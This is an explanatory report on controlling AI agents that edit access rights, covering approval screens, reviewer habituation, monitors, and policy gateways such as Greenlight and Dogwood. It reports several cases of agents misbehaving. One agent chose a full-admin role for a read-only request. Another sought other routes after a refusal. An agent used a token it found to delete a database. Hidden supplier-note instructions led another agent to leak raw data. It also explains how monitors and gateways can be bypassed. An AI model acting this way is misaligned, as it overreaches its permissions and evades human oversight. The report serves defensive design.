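*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. Rules that forbid an action apply first and have no exceptions. Other rules allow low-risk actions, and the remaining actions go to a person for approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar split for network connections. Codex, the company's coding agent, may contact expected destinations, can't contact unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

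The framework classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. For an access change, the possible damage depends largely on the privilege gained and the change's reach. Whether to require approval should also depend on how uncertain the prediction is.

A change to access rights is reversible only if the company can also undo its consequences, which makes reversibility harder to judge than it looks. An administrator can remove a contractors' group from a wiki group in seconds, but a contractor who has read a database password there still knows it, so the company has to replace the password too. If an agent deletes a payroll group, it can recreate the group the next morning, but the salaries will still be late.

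Privilege gained covers what the new access permits, especially whether it includes the power to change access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked the coding agent Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. An attempt to gain far more access than the request requires is a good reason to involve a person.

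Reach is a weak criterion by itself, as the canteen menu example shows, but it is useful for sensitive resources. The gate should add up related edits. Otherwise, an agent could add 100 people to a group in ten batches of ten without exceeding a limit of 50.

The payroll deletion would not need review because of its reach or the privilege gained. It would need review because of uncertainty if the logs are too short to rule out a quarterly job, and someone in the payroll team probably knows whether there is one. Asking a person helps only if that person knows more than the program or can find out, since otherwise the reviewer is guessing too.

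### What the reviewer sees, and who decides

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fit both groups). A request to approve "add Contractors to Wiki-Readers" similarly doesn't show what access the contractors would gain.

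A more useful prompt for that edit would show that 40 contractors will gain access to the wiki, as requested, and to three production secrets, which nobody requested. It would also show the path through the engineering group and include a warning that removing the group can't undo the disclosure of a secret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action.

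A reviewer's role also affects what they approve. *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) reports that authorization decisions lean toward business or security interests depending on the decider's perspective and circumstances. The project manager wants the contractors to start work today and has no reason to think about production secrets. The cloud team knows about the secrets but loses nothing if the project is late. A company could let the manager confirm that the contractors need the wiki, and use cascade analysis to find which team to ask about the secrets, in this case the cloud team.

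### Refusal and silence

An agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In an access system, an agent refused permission to nest the contractors' group inside another group could add the 40 contractors one at a time, giving them access to the same secrets. So a refusal should apply to the outcome ("contractors do not get these secrets") rather than to one command.

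Codex and Claude Code have rules for what happens after an automated reviewer refuses an action. OpenAI instructs Codex to find a "materially safer path" or to stop and ask the user. Codex also stops a run after repeated refusals, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code goes back to asking the user after an automated check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

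If the reviewer doesn't answer, the safest default for most changes is not to make them. But if the payroll account's access expires on Friday and the agent asks on Wednesday whether to renew it, a missing answer locks the account out. Approval requests therefore need a deadline and a named substitute reviewer, and in cases like this one, extending access briefly may be better than either renewing it or letting it expire. After any wait, the system also has to confirm, when it makes the change, that the approval still fits the current situation.

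### An experiment with four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of what a reviewer should see. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

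The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and lists the tool, file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one directly above the buttons. In this case, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support this description. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

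Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's restriction. Each participant used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

- an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt that added the exact details of the request
- a screen that also showed the user's restriction and a full log of earlier events in order of time
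- the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

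Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger differ only in how they arrange the facts, and unsafe approvals fell from 39 of 120 with the log to 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for the kind of task, the length of the workflow and other factors, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference, or caused a few. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

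The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps; participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The sample is tiny, but the result matters for access changes because the contractors' path to the secrets runs through several groups and a role. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for such cases and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

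The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, but no access systems. The participants had no colleagues waiting for an answer and knew nothing about the fictional organizations, and half the requests they saw were harmful.

### The monitor behind the ledger

The volunteers saw correct statements of consequence. In real use, a program has to work these out, and Hossain and colleagues tested one separately. Their monitor records what the agent does and ignores what the agent writes about its own actions. It also tracks where each file came from. If L(z) is the set of sources from which file z may derive, and an agent writes a new file z′ after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the monitor ensures that

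L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A new file inherits every source of every file that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of those files. This causes some false alarms but prevents the monitor from losing track of sensitive data. Before a consequential action, the monitor returns "unknown" if its record is incomplete, "violation" if the combined effect would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

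Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, ran as agents on tasks that contained an attack. When the system approved everything, the Llama agent carried out an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs. When the system blocked every violation and every unknown, that number fell to 6. For the Qwen agent, it fell from 58 to 7. Blocking also prevented some legitimate work. In 120 harmless runs, the Llama agent completed 100 tasks instead of 104, and the Qwen agent completed 106 instead of 110.

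In a further test, the monitor examined 120 scripted violations and 120 harmless cases. It flagged 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Eighty of the violations were cumulative, meaning they were recognizable only from earlier steps. The full monitor detected 86.2% of these, compared with 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without any record of the accumulated state. Comparing actions with the user's restriction was nearly as important. Without that comparison, the monitor detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alerts.

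These results depend on complete records. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's data, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. The agent also completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the system blocked every unknown. A company whose directory, cloud platform and applications each keep their own logs is probably closer to this situation than to one with complete records.

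### When one change in a hundred is harmful

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, but the share in a company is presumably far lower. If an agent proposed 1,000 access changes, 10 of them harmful, reviewers with the error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for the ordinary prompt would approve 5.5 harmful changes (10 × 0.55) and refuse about 82 harmless ones (990 × 0.083). At 16.3 seconds each, the 1,000 decisions would take about 4.5 hours.

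| Screen | Harmful changes approved, of 10 | Harmless changes refused, of 990 | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | about 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Full log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

The ledger stops about three more harmful changes than the ordinary prompt. For each additional harmful change stopped, roughly 19 more harmless changes are refused and reviewers spend another hour and a half. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the harmful change would expose production secrets, but not when it would only give someone access to an old newsletter.

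The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure here. In the experiment, participants decided correctly 68.3% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 80.8% with the ledger. If 10 in 1,000 changes were harmful, the same error rates would give 91.2% for the ordinary prompt and 85.7% for the ledger. An organization using this measure would therefore choose the ordinary prompt, even though it lets through more than twice as many harmful changes.

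Real reviewers may behave differently from the volunteers. After approving 99 harmless changes in a row, a reviewer may not look for harm in the next one, as people do when they expect every second request to be harmful. Such reviewers would wrongly refuse fewer requests but approve more harmful ones. Unlike the volunteers, employees also hear from colleagues whose requests they refuse. However, a payroll manager who knows the quarterly schedule could do much better than a stranger. The time estimates are probably too low, because a few long decisions raise the average well above the median.

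### How approval becomes a habit

Evidence from coding agents suggests that reviewers are much worse at catching dangerous requests when those requests are rare. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers of access changes refused harmful changes at the testers' overall rate, about 86% of those changes would get through.

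The testers may have been careless because they worked in a test environment, where a destructive command put nothing of their own at risk. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were low from the start. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

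Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so we can conclude little from this rate alone. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which is more informative. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, while a prompt often shows one command, so people may object more readily when they can see the purpose. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so some rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

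Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects. Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, for example because the code had improved.

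Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the gate off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". An organization should therefore test whether its gate waits for a person's approval, and not rely on the name of a setting.

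### Confidence without detection

Better review screens can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. A new screen listed the task's requirements, marked each as met or not, and linked each to the evidence.

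Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new screen and 72.9% with the old one, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 12 participants. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, up from 3.6. One cause may be that the marks on the new screen were based on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark.

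The best argument for building an approval screen from the access system's records, and not from the agent's summary, is that the records don't reflect the agent's misunderstandings, though they can be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong statement of consequence in their own design could likewise mislead reviewers who trust it. They have not yet tested how people respond to one.

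Asking reviewers to confirm that they have checked something won't solve this. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the payroll case, a diligent reviewer could open the group, see a single member, look up its last sign-in and approve the deletion without opening the job schedule.

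### Routine sign-off in access reviews

Periodic access reviews provide a much longer record of people approving access. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the rights they examined. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that, on average, 22.8% of the rights in medium and large organizations are excessive.

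If 22.8% of a company's 100,000 access rights were excessive and reviewers revoked 1.2% of all rights, they would remove at most 1,200 of the 22,800 excessive rights, or about one in 19. The two rates come from different places, and the revocation rate is an estimate, so this shows only how large the gap between excessive and revoked rights could be. Reviewers also have a reason to approve access, since colleagues complain about losing it but not about having too much.

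Poor access reviews have causes besides carelessness. In the interviews for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), the difficulties included the number of rights, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews and exceptional cases. A department head reviewing a permission with a cryptic name can't tell what it allows. The researchers then designed a screen that shows the context a reviewer needs, including the person's job and access history. It made reviews more efficient in most scenarios in their experiments, according to *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary by LERSSE, the research group behind the study.

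Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change, which was to preset the reviewer's answer. They asked 102 people at a university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review access rights in a fictional marketing department. Some saw every right already marked "accept", some saw every right marked "reject", and some had no preset answer. The presets significantly changed how participants revoked rights. The researchers also report time savings and less stress, but conclude that better decisions overall require more advanced means. Like a rule for unanswered requests, a preset determines what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Making "reject" the preset would remove more surplus access and probably also cause more lockouts.

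*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, advises companies to consider reviewing access less often if the reviews lead to few or insignificant changes. This makes sense if reviewers remove few rights because the existing access is appropriate. But reviewers who approve everything out of habit also remove few rights, and in that case less frequent reviews would leave surplus access in place for longer. A company can check which explanation applies by having someone who knows the systems examine a random sample of the approved rights.

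### Fewer approvals or a second reviewer

One response to habituation is to ask people for approval less often and give them more information. Trębacz and colleagues show how rarely people may need to be asked, using 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. An access system offers no comparable sandbox, because an edit to a live group affects real accounts at once. A company therefore can't rely on containment to skip approval for 93% of an agent's access changes, and it depends more on the quality of its predictions.

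Asking people for approval less often doesn't help if actions that should be blocked get through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who answered ordinary prompts with people who wrote their own rules about what an agent could do. In the first randomized sample, the rule-writing group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Across the whole study, that group also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules still sent them, compared with 40.3% in the other group. The rules had already filtered which actions reached them, so the difference in approval rates doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that people examine each prompt more carefully when they get fewer of them.

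The other response is to require a second person's approval, as AWS did for production access after the Kiro incident. If each reviewer with the ledger approves 24.2% of harmful changes, and their errors are independent, two reviewers will both approve about 6% of them.

The two ideas can be combined. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested flagged 113 of 120 harmful cases and 7 of 120 harmless ones, counting both violations and unknowns as flags. If a monitor with the same rates examined all 1,000 changes in the earlier example, it would flag about 67 of them, including about 9 of the 10 harmful ones.

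| Arrangement | Harmful changes made, of 10 | Harmless changes refused, of 990 | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the ledger reviews all 1,000 | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |
| The monitor blocks everything it flags | 0.6 | 58 | none |
| One person reviews what the monitor flags | 2.9 | 8 | 37 minutes |
| Two people review what it flags, and both must agree | 1.1 | 15 | 66 minutes |

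The table combines rates from separate experiments and assumes complete records, so it illustrates the choice but does not forecast results. Adding one reviewer to the monitor lets through about 50 harmless changes that the monitor alone would have blocked, but also about two additional harmful ones. A second reviewer stops most of those harmful changes and takes half an hour.

That last gain depends on reviewers making independent mistakes, and Anthropic's experiment gives a reason to doubt that they do. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, but they caught only 6. People tended to miss the same commands as the program, and two people who see the same screen are likely to make even more similar mistakes. A second reviewer may also be less careful because someone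 has already reviewed the change. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but have not tested either idea.

A second review is most useful when the second reviewer knows something the first doesn't. Another project manager would see a request to give 40 contractors access to a wiki and approve it. Someone from the cloud team would recognize that the role also leads to production secrets. Companies can reserve second reviews for the few changes that irreversibly expose information, risk locking out administrators, or give someone control over other people's access. For other changes, one informed reviewer with a short queue will probably do better than two with a long one. Anthropic now lets an automated check replace most approval prompts, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

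## Enforcing rules and approvals at the moment of change

A reviewer's refusal or a written rule prevents harm only if software stops the agent from making the change anyway. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the company's database and only afterward quoted its rule against destructive commands. Organizations therefore put a program between the agent and the systems it edits to check each request just before it takes effect. The program can apply fixed rules to each request, apply rules that also depend on earlier actions, or verify that a person approved that exact change.

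### Why the check runs outside the agent

When a rule is only part of an agent's instructions, the language model processes it along with the rest of its input and may not follow it. According to Computertrends, Shawn Bice of AWS draws a comparison with chess, where the game determines how the pieces can move and prompts have no effect.

AWS describes an agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", according to Help Net Security. The agent chooses what to request, and other services allow or deny the request. Their checks don't depend on the agent's reasoning, so they still hold if an attacker manipulates the agent through text it reads or if the agent's code has a bug.

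AWS enforces rules on agents at a gateway, a service that passes their requests to tools. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that security controls belong in this shared layer because each team would implement them differently in application code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the gateway checks each request against stored policies before allowing or denying access to the tool. If an agent asks to put the contractors' group inside the wiki group, the directory receives the request only if the policies allow it.

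The gateway's policies use Cedar, a language people can read and programs can analyze with formal logic. According to AWS's security blog, this approach can work at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. Unlike a language model, whose answers may vary, a short rule always gives the same answer to the same request.

The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a command to the hosting company. A gateway would not have stopped that command unless PocketOS had also blocked every other route. An organization can set the directory to accept edits only from the gateway's account, but an agent that finds an administrator's password could still sign in directly. Administrators who work in the directory's console also bypass the gateway's rules.

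### Greenlight: fixed rules on each call

AWS launched Greenlight in preview in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how a team uses it:

1. **Deny by default.** The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the team decides which to allow.
2. **Draft the rules.** The team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them.
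3. **Find conflicts.** Automated reasoning, a method based on mathematical logic, flags rules that contradict each other and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. **Replay recorded calls.** Before the team accepts a change to the rules, it can see which scenarios and which recorded calls the change would block.
5. **Deploy.** Greenlight sends the approved rules to the gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox for agents.
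6. **Block.** The gateway or sandbox stops any call that violates a rule before the call runs.

Later, the team can give Greenlight records of the agent's recent activity, and it proposes updated rules for people to review.

The replay is useful for finding rules that are too strict. Suppose a team proposes that an agent may never delete a group containing a service account. If the agent deleted 30 such groups last year and all 30 belonged to retired programs, the replay would show that the rule blocks legitimate work. It is less useful for finding rules that are too weak, because a harmful call nobody noticed looks like any other call in the log. Rules drafted from past behavior have the same weakness. If staff have always nested groups carelessly, careless nesting will look normal in the log.

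Rules also have to cover the details of a call, not just which tool an agent may use. AWS's open-source blog gives the example of an agent with permission to use a tool that queries a clinical database. That permission doesn't specify which patients' records the agent should see. AWS's answer is TOLAP, which controls access to individual objects. Similarly, permission to use a group-editing tool doesn't specify which groups an agent should edit.

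### What Greenlight's proofs cover

Greenlight's search can find a path that breaks a rule (a counterexample) or prove that no such path exists in the model. Greenlight relies on the same kind of reasoning AWS uses to compare access policies. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman says the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

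Bice's description is more cautious. According to Computertrends, he said that a proof applies only to the policies and system the organization has specified and modeled, and that each organization must decide which outcomes matter to it. He also called Greenlight one tool among several and said that AI safety has no miracle solution.

Bice's limitation matters because people state their rules in ordinary language, and software must translate them into logic. Suppose a company says that contractors must not read production secrets, and the language model translates this into a formal rule against adding a contractor's account to the engineering group. An agent then puts the contractors' group inside the wiki group, which is already inside the engineering group. This lets 40 contractors read the secrets without breaking the formal rule, so a proof that the agent cannot break that rule would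 still be correct.

In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), AWS director Preethi C N says Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". The value of that last 0.1% depends on whether the company's rules cover the harmful changes an agent attempts. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful changes and the rules cover 900 of them. Perfect enforcement stops 900, and 99.9% enforcement stops about 899. The other 100 get through either way, so writing better rules would help far more than enforcing the existing ones perfectly.

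Perfect enforcement is much more valuable when an agent keeps trying. If a check fails at random once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that attempts a forbidden change 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed rule that blocks the change will block it on every attempt.

### Which harmful changes a fixed rule stops

A fixed rule could block any of the four harmful changes used as examples so far, but it would also block ordinary work:

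| Harmful change | A fixed rule that blocks it | Ordinary work that the rule also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adds the contractors' group to the wiki group | No agent may put one group inside another | All harmless nesting |
| An agent deletes the payroll account's group | No agent may delete a group that contains a service account | Cleaning up after retired programs |
| An agent lets Dana approve payments when she can already create suppliers | No agent may grant the right to approve payments | Every legitimate grant of that right |
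| Two agents each remove one of the last two emergency administrators | No agent may remove an emergency administrator | Removing one whose password has leaked |

These rules are easy to write in hindsight. Without them, a fixed check would allow all four changes, because each agent had permission and each request was valid. The last rule is probably worth the inconvenience in most organizations, since people rarely need to remove an emergency administrator and can do it themselves. Banning all nested groups would be much more disruptive, and an agent could still give the 40 contractors the same access by adding them one at a time.

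Millward reports that Greenlight also looks for combinations of permissions that could let an agent do something unintended. This should help if one agent can both create suppliers and approve payments. In Dana's case, however, the dangerous combination belongs to an employee whose rights the agent edits. Greenlight could find it only if the model of the system included Dana's rights as well as the agent's.

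AWS plans to support multi-agent systems but does not yet, Help Net Security reports. A company can still apply the same simple ban to several agents at a shared gateway. But a rule such as "at least one emergency administrator must remain" depends on what other agents have just done, so checking each agent separately is not enough.

### Giving each agent its own identity

A rule for a particular agent works only if the gateway can identify which agent is calling. If an agent uses an employee's account, a rule can't easily allow the employee to delete a group but prevent the agent from doing so.

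AWS announced IAM for Agents at the same conference as Greenlight, according to ITPro. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that agents will use their own cryptographically verifiable identity instead of, for example, working with a human employee's permissions.

Biometric Update describes what appears to be the same service, without using its name. AWS assigns each agent's identity based on attestation, or evidence from the service that runs the agent, so the agent doesn't choose its own name. Agents can also use the identity to sign in to outside services that accept a common credential standard. The preview covers only two AWS services, AgentCore and one that runs software in containers.

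An organization that gives an agent a separate identity still has to decide how much the agent should be allowed to do. According to Observer, Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that he expects many jobs to need less. AWS is previewing a credential broker that lets an agent use outside applications on a user's behalf, within that user's existing permissions.

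Even a strict limit of this kind can be too loose for an agent that edits access. An administrator may have permission to nest groups and delete accounts throughout the company, so an agent with the same permissions could make all four harmful changes. A separate identity would let the company write narrower rules for that agent and find out afterward which agent made a change. It would not stop any of the four changes by itself, because in each case the agent was the one it claimed to be.

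### Rules that consult earlier actions

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood is open source and that AWS's gateway policies support it. Strands Box also runs on Dogwood, so both places where Greenlight deploys rules can enforce rules about sequences of agent actions.

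AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists several uses for these rules, which could apply to access changes as follows:

- **Rate limits:** an agent may edit at most 20 group memberships an hour.
- **Prerequisites:** an agent may not delete a group until it has looked up the scheduled jobs that depend on it.
- **Ordering:** an agent must create a replacement emergency account before it removes the old one.
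- **Cumulative effects:** an agent may add at most 50 people to a sensitive group in a day, however many calls it uses.

According to AWS's open-source blog, Dogwood rules can also refer to the outcomes of past actions. This makes prerequisites much stronger. If a rule only required the agent to open the job schedule, the agent could find the quarterly payroll run and still delete the group. A better rule would allow the deletion only if the search had found no job. Similarly, a company could allow each group edit only if a cascade analysis had first found no access beyond what the requester wanted. That would stop the contractor edit if the analysis included the cloud role.

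A history can also prevent an agent from completing a forbidden combination. Let H be the set of actions on record, a the action that the agent proposes, and F a list of forbidden combinations. The policy engine, the program that applies the rules, allows a only if

no combination in F is contained in H ∪ {a}

If the engine allows an action, it records the action before it considers another request. Suppose the only forbidden combination is "let Dana create suppliers" and "let Dana approve payments". In March, the record is empty, so the engine allows the first grant and records it. In June, the second grant would complete the combination, so the engine refuses it. By induction, agents can never complete a forbidden combination if the record starts without one, every relevant action goes through the engine, and the engine decides on requests one at a time.

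This guarantee doesn't cover combinations that nobody listed. A company with 200 distinct rights has 1,313,400 possible sets of three, too many to examine by hand. It helps to describe actions by the access they produce, so that every way of granting that access counts. If a forbidden combination instead names the command that nests one group inside another, an agent can get around the rule by adding people individually.

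The history also has to last long enough and cover the right agents. Dana's two grants are three months apart and come from separate runs, so an engine that starts a new history for each run would allow both. In the emergency administrators case, both agents need to share one history, and the engine has to record the first removal before deciding on the second.

Even a long history can be misleading. If an administrator manually removed Dana's right to create suppliers in May, the engine would still have a record of the March grant and would wrongly refuse the June request. If an administrator had made the March grant manually, the engine would have no record of it and would wrongly allow the June request. Checking Dana's current rights avoids both mistakes, so the current state is usually a better basis than the history for enforcing separation of duties.

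A history is more useful for facts that the current state doesn't contain. For instance, a company may want to stop an agent from sending messages externally after it has read a production password. Reading the password doesn't change the access records, so enforcing this rule requires a record of the agent's actions. Laboratory evidence also supports keeping such a record, although it comes from outside access systems. Without one, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested missed most violations that depended on earlier steps.

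### How an approval goes out of date

A person may take hours to approve a change, and the affected systems keep changing in the meantime. AWS's open-source blog mentions an assistant that waits until the next morning for an approval. Suppose a manager receives a request one afternoon to approve wiki access for the 40 members of the contractors' group. By morning, someone has added 15 more people to the group. The command is still "add Contractors to Wiki-Readers", but it would now give access to 55 people.

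The target can change too. If an administrator deletes a group and creates another with the same name, an approval that refers only to the name could apply to the wrong group. An agent could also receive approval for one edit, change a detail, and submit the new version. Or it might use the same approval twice, so that an approval to extend someone's access by 30 days gives them 60.

The longer an approval is pending, the more likely it is to be out of date. If a company makes 240 access changes a day, spread evenly, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of affecting a particular pending approval, then a wait of 16 hours allows 160 changes and a chance of about 55% that at least one affects the approval. For a wait of 15 minutes, the chance is about 1%. The even spread is a simplification, since most companies make fewer changes at night.

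Microsoft's sign-in agent can make a change as soon as someone approves it in ServiceNow. This shortens the delay after the decision, but it does not help if the facts changed while the request was waiting for review.

### Tying an approval to one exact change

An organization can address this by storing each approval as a record that works only once and expires. The record would contain the exact edit, the permanent identifiers of the groups and accounts involved, the effects that the reviewer saw, and the name of the reviewer. When the agent tries to make the change, the enforcement program would:

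1. hold back other changes that could affect this one
2. confirm that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used it
3. confirm that the proposed edit is identical to the approved one
4. predict the effects again from the current state and compare them with those the reviewer saw
5. mark the approval as used and make the change, or return the request to the reviewer

The program holds back other changes only while it carries out these steps, which usually takes much less time than a person needs to decide on a request. If it held them back from the moment the agent asked for approval, one unanswered request could block other people's work overnight.

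The fourth step can be strict or lenient. A strict program cancels the approval if any record the approval depends on has changed. This is simple, but a new engineer joining the engineering group would cancel the approval for the contractors, even though the reviewer would make the same decision. A lenient program cancels the approval only if the predicted effects have changed. This causes fewer interruptions but relies more on the prediction being right.

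The fifth step can fail partway if the access system can't update the approval and make the change as a single operation. If the program marks the approval as used and then crashes, the change may never happen and the agent has to ask again. If it makes the change first and crashes before marking the approval as used, the agent may make the change twice. The first failure is safer in most cases when granting access. But it could cause a lockout if a renewal is urgent, so the program should alert someone when it can't confirm that the change went through.

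This method would stop the removal of the second emergency administrator. Suppose managers approve both removal requests while two administrators exist, expecting one to remain each time. After the first removal, when the other agent tries to use its approval, the program predicts that no administrator will remain and sends the request back.

It would not stop the other three harmful changes. If the analysis omits the cloud role, the prediction at the moment of change will omit it too, and the program will make exactly the edit that the manager approved. The payroll group has the same member on the days of approval and deletion. Dana's June request is still current when the agent carries it out, and the finance manager did approve it. Tying approvals to exact changes ensures that people get what they approved, but they can still be wrong to approve it.

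Approving the nesting of one group inside another also doesn't control later changes. Once the contractors' group is inside the wiki group, anyone who joins the contractors next month also gets access to the wiki and to anything that can be reached through it, and no one has to approve the nesting again. The company therefore has to treat each new membership as a separate access change and predict what access it will give.

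### Who answers for the rules

Computertrends reports that Bice describes AWS's goal as moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person would supervise an agent whose main limits someone had verified in advance, rather than checking every step. People would review far fewer actions, but each decision would matter more, because wrongly approving a rule may allow the same mistake every time the agent works, while wrongly approving one group edit causes a single mistake.

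A team may also review rules less carefully after Greenlight has drafted 100 sensible ones in a row, just as Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Replaying recorded calls gives the team something concrete to examine, but it mainly shows what a rule would block, not what it would miss.

Someone needs to be clearly responsible for the rules. Observer reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends putting named people in charge of AI agents and keeping records of what the agents do. For an agent that edits access, those records would ideally include the rule and the approval that allowed each change, so that an investigator can tell whether the rule was wrong or the software failed to enforce it.

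Madelein van der Hout of Forrester told Observer that customers should consider independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls. The AgentCore default role, which AWS took about nine months to fix, is a good reason to follow this advice. A company can also run a simple test itself. It can create a dummy group with no real access, forbid the agent to edit it, and then try to make the edit through the gateway, through the directory's API and with any other credentials the agent can find.

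## Staged rollout, limits on the agent's powers, and undoing a change

Some harmful changes will get past both the prediction and the reviewer. A company can limit the damage by applying a change to a few people first, restricting what the agent can do, and preparing to undo its changes.

### Five phases, from low to high impact

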